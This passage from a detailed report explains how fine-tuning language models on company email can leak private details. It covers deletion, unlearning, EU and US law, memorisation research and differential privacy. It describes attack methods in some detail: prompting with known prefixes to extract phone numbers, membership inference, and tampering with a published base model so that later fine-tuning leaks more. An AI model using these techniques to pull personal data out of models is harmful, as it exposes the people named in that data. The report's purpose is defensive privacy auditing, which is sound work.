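Removing some addresses also exposed others. When the researchers deleted every address they had extracted, retrained from the original model and ran the same prompts, a different set of addresses came out. They had to repeat this until the fourth update before the prompts produced none. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained on the unchanged data exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result. The original model had already assigned fairly high probabilities to the newly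 exposed addresses, so they were probably close to leaking before the deletions.

Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, mostly in a small, dated model. But employees' addresses usually share a domain and a format, and this kind of overlap seems to cause the effect. If the firm fine-tunes a model and later retrains it without Daniel's records, it should test again for leaks about everyone else.

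### What each kind of deletion can prove

Suppose Daniel learns about the email and asks the firm to delete it everywhere. Deleting it from the index is simple if the firm stored the original message's ID with every passage. The software deletes all passages with that ID, and an administrator then searches for the ID and for a distinctive phrase. If neither search finds anything, the text can no longer be retrieved from the live index, although another email may still describe the operation in different words. Some index software only marks a passage as deleted and erases it from the disk later, so the firm should find out when that happens and how long backups are kept.

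For a tuned model, the strongest option is to remove the email from the training file and train again from the original base model, which researchers call *exact unlearning*. If no copy of the email remains in the file, the new adapter can't have learned anything from it, so the firm doesn't have to test the model's answers to prove that. The firm must keep reliable records of which file and base model it used. It also has to keep the sensitive training file, or be able to rebuild it, to honour the next request. And it must destroy the old adapter and checkpoints, or a thief could still use them.

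*Machine unlearning* adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. An early method runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable, which can damage the model's other abilities. Szep and colleagues tested a newer method, UnDial, which lowers the model's scores for the unwanted tokens and then trains the model to match the adjusted scores. They also tried training the model to prefer a masked version of a passage to the original. On the whole, these two methods reduced leaks with a more predictable loss of performance than methods that act during fine-tuning.

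That helps with prevention, but it has little bearing on Daniel's request. Szep and colleagues unlearned one set of names and measured leakage on a different set. They showed that a model can become less likely to complete names in general, which is different from erasing a particular record.

After unlearning, the firm could show only that certain tests no longer recover the email. Other prompts might still recover it, and someone who holds the weights may be able to restore data that seemed forgotten. Borkar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unlearning made other people's training records easier to detect. Unlearning therefore makes more sense for a provider with a very large model than for a firm that can retrain a small adapter.

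### Lawful use in Europe

If the firm is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to have a lawful basis for using people's data. Consent is a poor choice, because employees may not feel free to refuse and the firm would have to ask every outside correspondent. The firm would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions for this. The firm must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the firm's.

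Searching selected project mail has a reasonable chance of passing the legitimate interests test. Fine-tuning on every mailbox would probably fail on necessity, since retrieval answers the same questions with less data. People's reasonable expectations also count, and Daniel had asked that nobody else know. Health data needs an additional justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, and legitimate interests is not one of those it accepts.

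On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies on behalf of the EU, declared in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. It was concerned partly about people like Ines's friend, who are unlikely to know that a correspondent's assistant can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their assistants accessed, but the regulator got them to commit not to. It did not name them, so it is unclear whether Google will change the terms that let it train on excerpts from connected email. The statement concerns technology companies' own models, but a firm that fine-tuned a model on its mail would face the same objection from outside correspondents.

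The GDPR should not apply to Ines's private index on her laptop, because it exempts individuals engaged in purely personal or household activities. The exemption would not cover her if she used the mailbox for a business, and she would probably lose it if she published her adapter for anyone to download. It also doesn't cover a company that provides a hosted assistant, even when its customers use the assistant only at home.

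### Erasure, and whether weights are personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Daniel the right to have his data erased in several situations, for example if the firm no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. The firm normally has a month to respond, and can refuse if it needs the record for a legal claim or must keep it by law. The right covers the email and its copy in an index. It covers an adapter only if the adapter's weights count as personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they do.

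Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data. A model splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments, and its weights record how fragments tend to follow one another, which the authority considers information about language, not about Mia Müller. The authority accepted that people have extracted training data from fine-tuned models, but argued that such attacks take too much effort, and may be unlawful, so they don't count as a reasonable means of identifying someone. On this view, a person could demand the erasure of prompts and answers that mention them, but not of the model.

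Five months later the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. In its view, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, and regulators have to decide case by case. Hamburg holds that unlawful training by the developer doesn't affect whether using the model afterwards is lawful. But if a model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects another organisation that deploys it to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

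The EDPB has the better argument, at least for fine-tuned models. Splitting a name into fragments doesn't matter if the model can put them back together, and one recovered sentence about Daniel would be enough to harm him. Hamburg's point about effort is also weak inside a firm, where an insider may have both the model and the original emails to check its answers against. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The firm should assume that the right to erasure can apply to its adapters.

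### Proposed changes in the EU, and the United States

The EU is considering changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission originally wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer have counted as personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition.

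*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that the Council would restore part of the idea for pseudonymised data, which would not be personal for a third party who cannot identify the people in it. Lermen and colleagues' results will make it harder for a recipient to claim that it cannot identify them.

Another new provision, Article 88bis, would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. KIberblick reads this as preserving the balancing of interests, but the campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Health data could appear in training material only incidentally, and a company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. A company that couldn't remove information about Daniel's operation from its model's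 weights might therefore comply by filtering the model's output, but the filter wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights from extracting that information.

None of these changes is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

The United States relies on state privacy laws, federal laws for particular sectors such as health care, and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Since 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is closer to the EDPB's view than to Hamburg's. The law mostly covers larger businesses and those that handle many people's data, so a firm of 40 people might fall outside it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the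 maker of a photo app, to delete models it had developed with its users' pictures.

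## How fine-tuning makes a model repeat private records

If the firm fine-tunes a model on its mail anyway, the amount of leakage will depend heavily on how often each record appears in the training file and on the training settings. In one recent experiment, researchers recovered fewer than 1% of the contact details that appeared once in the file. In another experiment, which trained one of the same models more aggressively, researchers recovered a third.

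### How a phone number gets into the weights

Suppose an email in the training file says "you can reach Priya at home on", followed by a ten-digit number, and each digit is one token. Before training, the model has no information about the number, so it gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1. The training program scores every token with a *loss* of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Each digit has a loss of 2.3, and the ten together have a loss of 23. A predictable word such as "on", with a probability of 0.9, has a loss of only 0.1.

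The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. The pressure to raise the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is nine times as strong for each digit as for "on". Other emails contain other phone numbers, which push the model towards different digits. Training can reduce the loss on all the emails only if the predicted digits depend on what distinguishes one email from another, such as Priya's name and the wording before the number. The weights therefore come to store a link between that context and the digits that follow it.

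An attacker's success therefore depends partly on how much of the surrounding text they know. In the German hospital records, Szep and colleagues' success rose sharply when they supplied 50 tokens of text instead of 25, but only slightly when they supplied more.

Each further copy of the email pushes the weights in the same direction, and a few extra copies can suddenly make a ten-digit number easy to recover. Many systems use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token. If every correct digit has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding produces the whole number every time. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities would produce it about once in 165 attempts, since 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006. At lower probabilities, a wrong digit may be the most probable at one position, so greedy decoding gets the number wrong.

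Experiments with random strings suggest that a model stores memorized data partly in its feed-forward layers, which process the information that its attention layers gather from earlier tokens. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on one set of random strings of ones and zeros, then on another set until the models had forgotten the first. When the researchers restored the feed-forward layers from the first round of training, the models recalled some of the first set again.

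The models also memorised the second set faster than the first. This suggests that a model's original training may make it better at memorising whatever the firm adds later.

An adapter is probably large enough to store a lot of private data. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that their models could hold 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, and a ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits. A small adapter for Llama 3.2 1B has 5.6 million weights, so at 0.5 bits per weight it could hold more than 80,000 phone numbers. Adapters may hold much less per weight than that, but a firm of 40 people can't assume that an adapter is too small to store its records.

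### Training length and learning rate

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation by training two models, each on a different half of a set of records. Both models can learn general patterns, such as the format of a phone number. If the model trained on a particular record gives the private details in that record a higher probability than the other model does, this suggests memorisation.

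One test used files on fictional job applicants. The researchers calculated each applicant's portal number from six details in the file, using a hidden rule. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model linked each number to the applicant's name and ID instead. Real phone numbers follow no such rule, so a model can only memorise them.

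Trainers usually keep some records out of training and stop when the loss on those records stops improving. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising after this point, until they had trained for about ten times as long. Stopping on time prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with details such as the phone numbers in a collection of student essays. Most of the loss on held-back essays comes from ordinary prose, so training continues while the model is still getting better at predicting that prose, and every extra pass makes it memorise the phone numbers more strongly.

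*Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar problem in GPT-2. For part of training, loss on held-out text barely changed while a membership inference attack became more successful.

Memorisation also increased when the training set was smaller or the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was higher. If the firm fine-tunes, it should use the lowest learning rate that gives acceptable results and stop as soon as the held-back loss levels off. It should not treat a low held-back loss as evidence of privacy.

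Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also developed a penalty that weakens training on any token that one model predicts far better than the other. It brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance, but it offers no formal guarantee.

### An experiment with 800 planted details

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how leakage grows with repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a training file. Researchers call such planted secrets *canaries*. Each canary appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, with 200 appearing once and 80 appearing 50 times, for a total of 8,450 training examples. Another 75,000 examples covered three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging how two sentences relate, and picking out personal details from a text.

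The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They made three passes through the file, so each model trained three times even on a canary that appeared in the file only once. They then gave each model the text that came just before each canary and counted the canary as recovered if the model's greedy answer contained the right address or number.

They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. *Gradient clipping* limits how much any one example can adjust the weights. Differentially private training clips gradients and adds random noise to limit what the model can reveal about any one example. The table gives the percentage of canaries recovered, averaged over three runs.

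| Model and training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, clipping | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B, clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
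| VaultGemma 1B, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| VaultGemma 1B, clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four, differentially private | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each level of repetition used different canaries, so some might have been easier to memorise than others. To check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 canaries at five levels of repetition. The share recovered rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five copies and 90% with ten, which confirms that repetition was the main cause.

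Clipping delayed leakage in Llama and Gemma 2, but those models still leaked everything at 50 copies. Gemma 3 leaked more at 50 copies with clipping than without it. Clipping probably fails when a record is repeated many times because the limit applies to each copy separately, so 50 copies can still lead to 50 adjustments in the same direction.

With differentially private training, the researchers recovered no canaries in 9,600 attempts, or when they sampled ten answers for each canary. This is strong evidence, but with only 80 canaries repeated 50 times each, the true recovery rate for one of these models could be as high as about 4%.

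The protection also made the models less accurate. On the sentence task, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 and from 74.6% to 58.0% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the same as guessing among the three answers. With settings chosen separately for each model, the loss shrank to about eight percentage points for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but stayed above 30 for Llama. Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy and often improved it.

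In the table, Gemma 3 and VaultGemma leak much less than the other two models, but this seems to depend on the training settings. For the main comparison, Noor and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every model. When they instead chose the settings that gave each model its best task performance, Gemma 3 with ordinary training leaked 29.8% of the canaries that appeared once, though this varied widely between runs. At ten copies, Gemma 3 leaked 93.6% and VaultGemma 95.8%, both more than Llama's 69.3%. The firm therefore can't rely on its choice of model to keep records private. VaultGemma's developers trained it from scratch with differential privacy, but that protects only its original training data, not the records a customer adds.

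Noor and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other kinds of private information, larger models, proprietary systems or training that changes every weight. Better prompts or more attempts might recover more private data. Their test may also favor an attacker unusually strongly, because one of the training tasks teaches the model to output personal details.

### Extraction from real email

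The Enron archive has been the usual source of real email for these tests. In *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) tuned a GPT-3 model through OpenAI's service to sort Enron emails into folders. They sent it 1,800 prompts, either blank or made from random web text, and recovered 256 details from the training emails. Only 51 were people's names, and the rest included companies, cities and sums of money. A second model, which wrote emails from subject lines, revealed over a quarter of the details in its 149 training emails. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but these results showed early on that customers could extract training data through a commercial service without access to the model's weights.

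Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, ran a test closer to the firm's situation. They mixed 2,000 Enron emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others. Each of the 2,000 appeared between one and five times. They trained adapters on this data, then gave each model the text before a phone number. Llama 3.2 1B completed 33.5% of the numbers from emails that appeared once and 73.6% of those from emails that appeared five times. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the figures were 44.8% and 94.4%.

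Noor and colleagues used the same Llama model, adapter rank and number of passes as Al Sahili and colleagues, yet recovered none of the details that appeared once and 16.4% of those that appeared five times. Other training settings probably explain much of the gap, since Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high and adjusted the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 64.

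The Enron figures may also be too high. The archive is public, so the models may have trained on it before fine-tuning, and Al Sahili and colleagues did not report how many phone numbers the models could complete at that stage. People repeat their phone numbers in email signatures, so even if an email appears only once in the training file, the number in it may appear more than once.

But earlier training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-weight model that fills in gaps in a text instead of always writing from left to right. Before fine-tuning on Enron, the model could complete almost no private details. After five passes, between 18% and 35% of its answers were correct, depending on how much of the surrounding text it had.

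### Details that appear only in the input

Szep and colleagues' hospital test suggested that a model can also memorise details that it sees only in its inputs. The untuned model made 25 correct completions. After fine-tuning, one of five training runs produced 91, and the other four produced between 29 and 36. None of the tuned models completed more distinct names than the untuned one. On a set of synthetic financial documents, fine-tuning raised successful completions only from 10.0% to 11.3%.

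The researchers also counted any name from the hospital records that a model produced, even if it belonged to another patient. When they framed the request as a data-recovery task, the tuned model produced 17,725 distinct names, only slightly more than the untuned model's 17,282. Names are easy to guess because many people share them, whereas a model is very unlikely to produce a particular ten-digit number by chance.

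Information in a training input can also help an attacker retrieve the answer paired with it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to diagnose patients from case descriptions that included an invented patient ID. Training adjusted the weights only to improve the diagnosis, but the models still learned to link some IDs to diagnoses. If a firm trains a model to write email replies, a client's name from an incoming email could similarly help someone recover the confidential reply.

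### Tampered base models

Anyone can publish a model for download, including one altered to leak more of the data that users later fine-tune it on. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works when the attacker knows how some of the victim's records begin. The attacker adds false endings to those beginnings and trains the model to make the false endings less probable, stopping before its general performance suffers. When the victim later fine-tunes the model, it fits the real records more closely than an untampered one would. The attacker can then prompt the fine-tuned model with the beginnings to try to extract the rest of the records.

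Rashid and colleagues tested 500 records at a time. With full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, tampering with the model increased the number of news passages they recovered from 93 to 177 and personal records from 8 to 32. With a LoRA adapter, recoveries rose from 6 to 18 for news passages and from 0 to 5 for personal records. Adapters greatly reduced the leakage but did not stop the attack. In another test, differentially private training cut recoveries from the tampered model from 19 to 4 or 5, but made the model much worse at predicting text.

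An attacker who knew more of each record recovered more records. The researchers recovered 95 news passages from the tampered model when they had the first tenth of each passage, and 326 when they had the first half.

Tampering usually had little effect on how well the tuned model predicted ordinary text. Predictions got clearly worse in one set of tests, but a victim with no clean model to compare would probably not notice. The firm should download its base model from the original developer's account, check the file against the developer's published checksum if there is one, and avoid modified copies from strangers. A former employee or client would already know the opening words of many of the firm's emails, but would also need access to the tuned model or a stolen copy.

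### Do larger models leak more?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current assistants. Larger models tend to memorise more than smaller ones trained the same way. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the AUC of a membership inference attack rose from 0.889 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.984 for GPT-2 XL. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise a random string.

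But trainers don't normally use the same settings for every model size. According to *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), larger models work best with lower learning rates, which reduce memorisation. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped training each model at the point where its loss on held-back data was lowest, they found that size had no consistent effect on memorisation. On the student essays, their largest model memorised the most when all sizes shared a learning rate, but the least when they lowered its rate.

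Some apparent memorisation in large models is also just good prediction. Al Sahili and colleagues gave models the first half of passages that appeared once in their original training data. A model with 125 million weights completed 19.8% of them exactly, and one with 6 billion completed 70.6%. However, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that around 40% of the sequences it examined from the same benchmark were statistically common text, which a good model could complete without memorising it.

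The effects of repetition, learning rate and training length probably carry over to larger models, because they follow from how training works. The firm would still have to test its own model, because the percentages don't carry over.

### What the curve means for the firm's mail

Take again the thread of ten emails among four people, in which everyone quotes everything that came before. If the opening message contains a client's private phone number, each stage of cleaning leaves a different number of copies. These are the chances of recovering the number under Noor and colleagues' main settings, with ordinary training:

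| Training file | Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw export | 40 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 8–62% |
| One copy of each email | 10 | 64% | 88% | 1% |
| Quoted text removed | 1 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Removing whole duplicate emails is therefore not enough, and stripping the quoted text makes a large difference. The firm should strip signatures too. If Daniel has sent 2,000 emails with his mobile number at the bottom, the number will still appear 2,000 times after the firm removes duplicates and quoted text, always after the same few words.

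The last row is not a guarantee, because with settings like those in the Enron experiment, a single copy might be enough a third of the time or more. The curve also measures only exact recovery of an address or number, and the office manager's email could do harm even if the model doesn't repeat it exactly. A colleague who types "Daniel is away in March because he is having" needs only one or two more words. The model might guess "surgery" without having memorised anything, and colleagues could still believe it.

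Ines has less text than the firm, so an adapter may memorise more of each message. Her address and phone number probably appear in hundreds of messages. She should remove both before training, since her mail program can add them to each draft in a signature.

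## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what even a more skilful attacker might recover from a model. Removing duplicates, stripping signatures and stopping training early all make a model memorise less, but they set no such limit. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and trainers achieve it by adding measured amounts of random noise at every step. This noise prevented Noor and colleagues from recovering any of their planted details from privately trained models, but it also made those models less accurate.

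### The definition

Imagine that the firm trains its model twice, once on all its emails and once on all of them except the office manager's email about Daniel. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. If every possible model is almost as likely to come out of one run as out of the other, nobody can learn much about that email by studying the model. The formal definition puts a number on "almost":

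Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the training procedure, including its random choices. D and D′ are two training files that differ by one record, in this case the email. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a sentence about Daniel with "back operation". Pr means probability. The inequality must hold for every such pair, in either order, and for every S.

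The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 they are practically the same, and at ε = 1 a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the email as without it. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), practitioners usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data.

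The definition also limits membership inference, because S can be the set of models on which an attacker's test flags a particular email as having been in the file. Suppose the test flags only 0.1% of emails that were not in the file. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so the test can flag at most 148 × 0.1%, or about 15%, of the emails that were. If the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, that maximum rises to 99.3% at the same ε, which is almost no limit.

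The table gives the limits for other budgets, ignoring δ. The last column is for an attacker who guesses whether an email was in the file when both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| ε | Most a test can catch with 0.1% false alarms | Highest success rate for an even-odds guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

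Many experiments use ε = 8, which guarantees almost no privacy. The case for training at that level depends on what attackers have recovered in tests.

The guarantee covers anything someone later does with the model, as long as they don't go back to the emails. It therefore still holds if a thief takes the weights, and it covers any imitation emails the model writes. But budgets add up, so if the firm trains three adapters on the same emails at ε = 2 each, the simplest accounting gives a total of ε = 6. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from guessing "surgery" without having seen the email.

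### One step of private training

The standard procedure is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. A *gradient* is a list with one number for each trained weight, and it shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the procedure in full. One step goes like this:

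1. Draw a random batch of emails from the training file.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each email. Ordinary training needs only the average, so this takes extra memory or time.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit, C. If C is 1 and the model has only two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
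4. Add the clipped gradients together, which gives (0.9, 1.2).
5. Add random noise to each number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
7. Add the step to the running account of the budget. In practice, trainers usually choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps in advance, and accounting software works out how large σ must be.

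Clipping prevents any single email from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Patterns shared by many emails, such as the way the firm addresses its clients, add up across the batch and stand out from the noise. Large batches therefore help a great deal. Google trained VaultGemma from scratch with differential privacy, using about 518,000 passages in each step, according to *VaultGemma* (2025), whereas the firm has only 400,000 emails in total.

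### One email or one person

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Suppose each email counts separately, ε is 5, and Priya's home number appears in 50 emails. Removing one email can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^5. Comparing the model with one that had never seen her number means removing all 50, which raises the limit to e^250, a 109-digit number. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit that large gives Priya no useful guarantee. Chua and colleagues note that tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, so an ε of 250 is a general worst case, but the protection still weakens with each email that contains her number.

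VaultGemma has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, and repeated passages count as separate records. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, so by the simple rule, the bound for a passage sampled seven times rises to 14.

*User-level* privacy treats everything from one person as a single record, so D and D′ differ by all of that person's emails. One way to achieve it is to keep at most, say, ten emails per person and add enough noise to hide all ten. Another is to change DP-SGD so that each step draws a batch of people. The program averages the gradients from several of each person's emails, clips that average, and adds noise to the total. The clipping puts the same limit on each person's influence on a step, whether they have two emails or 5,000.

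Chua and colleagues tested both methods on about 240,000 Enron emails, treating each sender as one person. Senders had 13 emails on average, but half had two or fewer and one had 5,049, so a guarantee for each email would have protected them very unequally. The researchers trained an adapter for the smallest GPT-2 and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With sampling by person, perplexity was 18.6 without noise, 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1. Capping the number of emails gave almost the same results. On a collection of book summaries, where each book counted as one person, perplexity rose much less, from 24.1 without noise to 27.0 at ε = 8.

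The Enron data had about 18,000 senders, while the firm has 40 employees. If C and σ are both 1, the employees' clipped gradients can add up to a length of at most 40 in one step. The noise added across the 5.6 million weights of a small adapter has a length of about 2,400. Training can work even when the noise is larger than the signal, because noise partly cancels out over many steps, but 40 to 2,400 is a very poor ratio. The ratio would get worse because the privacy accounting requires more noise when the same people take part in almost every step. Including outside correspondents would raise the number of people, but the firm mostly wants the model to learn from its own staff.

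User-level privacy may also fail to protect Daniel, who didn't write the email about his operation. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) explains that differential privacy hides who contributed a record, but not necessarily whom it is about. If only the office manager mentions the operation, hiding her contribution hides the operation too, but if four colleagues discuss it, the model can learn about it from any of them. The firm could treat all the emails that mention Daniel as one record, but most emails mention several people, so the groups for different people would overlap.

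User-level privacy makes no sense for Ines if she is the user, because the model would have to come out almost the same without any of her writing, and then it couldn't learn her style. She could instead treat everything she wrote to one correspondent as a single record, which would protect the friend with the divorce. But she might have only a few hundred correspondents, so the noise would again be large compared with the signal.

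### What attackers recover in practice

Lukas and colleagues ran one of the first careful tests of whether private training keeps names and addresses from leaking. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of health-care providers, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8 for each sentence. They had each model write about four million tokens without a prompt, then counted the identifiers that came from the training data, excluding any that the original GPT-2 also produced.

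The largest model tested this way revealed 23% of the identifiers in the court cases after ordinary training and 3% after private training. The figure fell from 7% to 2% for the Enron emails and from 14% to 6.5% for the reviews. Identifiers that appeared in more places leaked more often. On the court cases, only about 3% of the identifiers that the private model wrote were real, so an attacker would have had trouble picking out the real ones. The private models didn't reveal long identifiers.

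In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) compared several ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 on data containing about 90 planted copies of a secret code. Without noise, models could reproduce the code after full fine-tuning or LoRA. Even at ε = 50, the models ranked the true code far lower among the alternatives. The AUC of a membership inference attack fell from as high as 0.98 to about 0.58, and reducing ε further barely changed it. The formula gives no meaningful guarantee for 90 copies at ε = 50, so noise evidently protects against these attacks far better than can be proved.

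Stronger attackers do better. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested four ways of adapting Pythia 1B on six datasets. Their strongest attacker trains a comparison model in the same way as the target, on similar data, and looks for text that the target predicts unusually well. A weaker attacker uses the public base model for comparison. These are the AUCs for Enron email:

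| Tuning method | Attacker's comparison model | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Trained like the target | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trained like the target | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| LoRA | Public base model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | Public base model | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk and suggest keeping ε below 0.1. But some of their scores are too high to be leakage from private training. At ε = 0.1, differential privacy limits the AUC to about 0.55 when training records are chosen at random, but full fine-tuning produced AUCs of 0.66 on Enron and 0.80 on computer code. Perhaps the comparison model had trained on the texts used as non-members, the two groups of texts differed in some other way, or the private training had a fault. Any of these could also have inflated the scores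 at ε = 8, which weakens the case for keeping ε below 0.1.

They also found that private records leaked more when they resembled the base model's original training data, even if the model had never seen those records. The firm's ordinary business email may therefore be more exposed than text in an unusual format.

Du and colleagues found that full fine-tuning gave the best balance of privacy and quality, while Marek and colleagues found that LoRA did. Marek's study is more recent and used more datasets and newer models. LoRA is also much cheaper, so it is the better starting point for the firm. Du and colleagues advise against prefix tuning, which trains a short list of extra numbers at each layer, because noise badly damaged its predictions.

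Private fine-tuning can't remove what a base model already knows or can guess. When Szep and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-weight model on the German hospital records at ε = 6, it correctly completed 50 names from their context and first letter, compared with 48 after ordinary tuning and 83 before any tuning. Private tuning helped more with their 1-billion-weight model. Averaged over several runs, the number of times it produced a name from the records fell from 1,562 to 327, while its score for writing follow-up plans fell only from 0.719 to 0.701.

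Good results against known attacks can also mislead. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, trained a small Gemma model on Enron email with so little noise that the formal limit was meaningless. Every older type of canary they planted suggested low leakage, but a new type, unusual emails written by a language model, revealed a worrying amount.

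The same researchers also tested whether releasing only generated emails is safe. They fine-tuned a larger Gemma model without noise, used it to generate 100,000 emails, and trained a second model on those. They could still detect many canaries from the second model and reconstruct some. A firm that wants to share generated emails should therefore train the generator with differential privacy, so that the guarantee also covers the emails.

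### Protections without this guarantee

*Regularisation* adds a penalty during training for behaviour the trainer doesn't want. Szep and colleagues penalised their model for predicting names, but this increased leaks from the hospital records. Given the context and first letter of a name, the model completed it correctly 6,841 times, compared with 91 after ordinary tuning, though the 6,841 completions covered only 142 distinct names. On synthetic financial documents, the penalty reduced leaks slightly.

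*Preference training* teaches a tuned model to favour passages with names masked over the originals. In the 8-billion-weight model, correct completions fell from 48 to 3, while the quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. This was a far better result than private training gave at that size. Preference training also did better in the small model when the researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt without giving the first letter. The model produced 42 correct names after preference training, 71 after ordinary tuning and 91 after private training. Combining preference and private training gave 107. These figures come from single training runs, and results varied considerably between runs.

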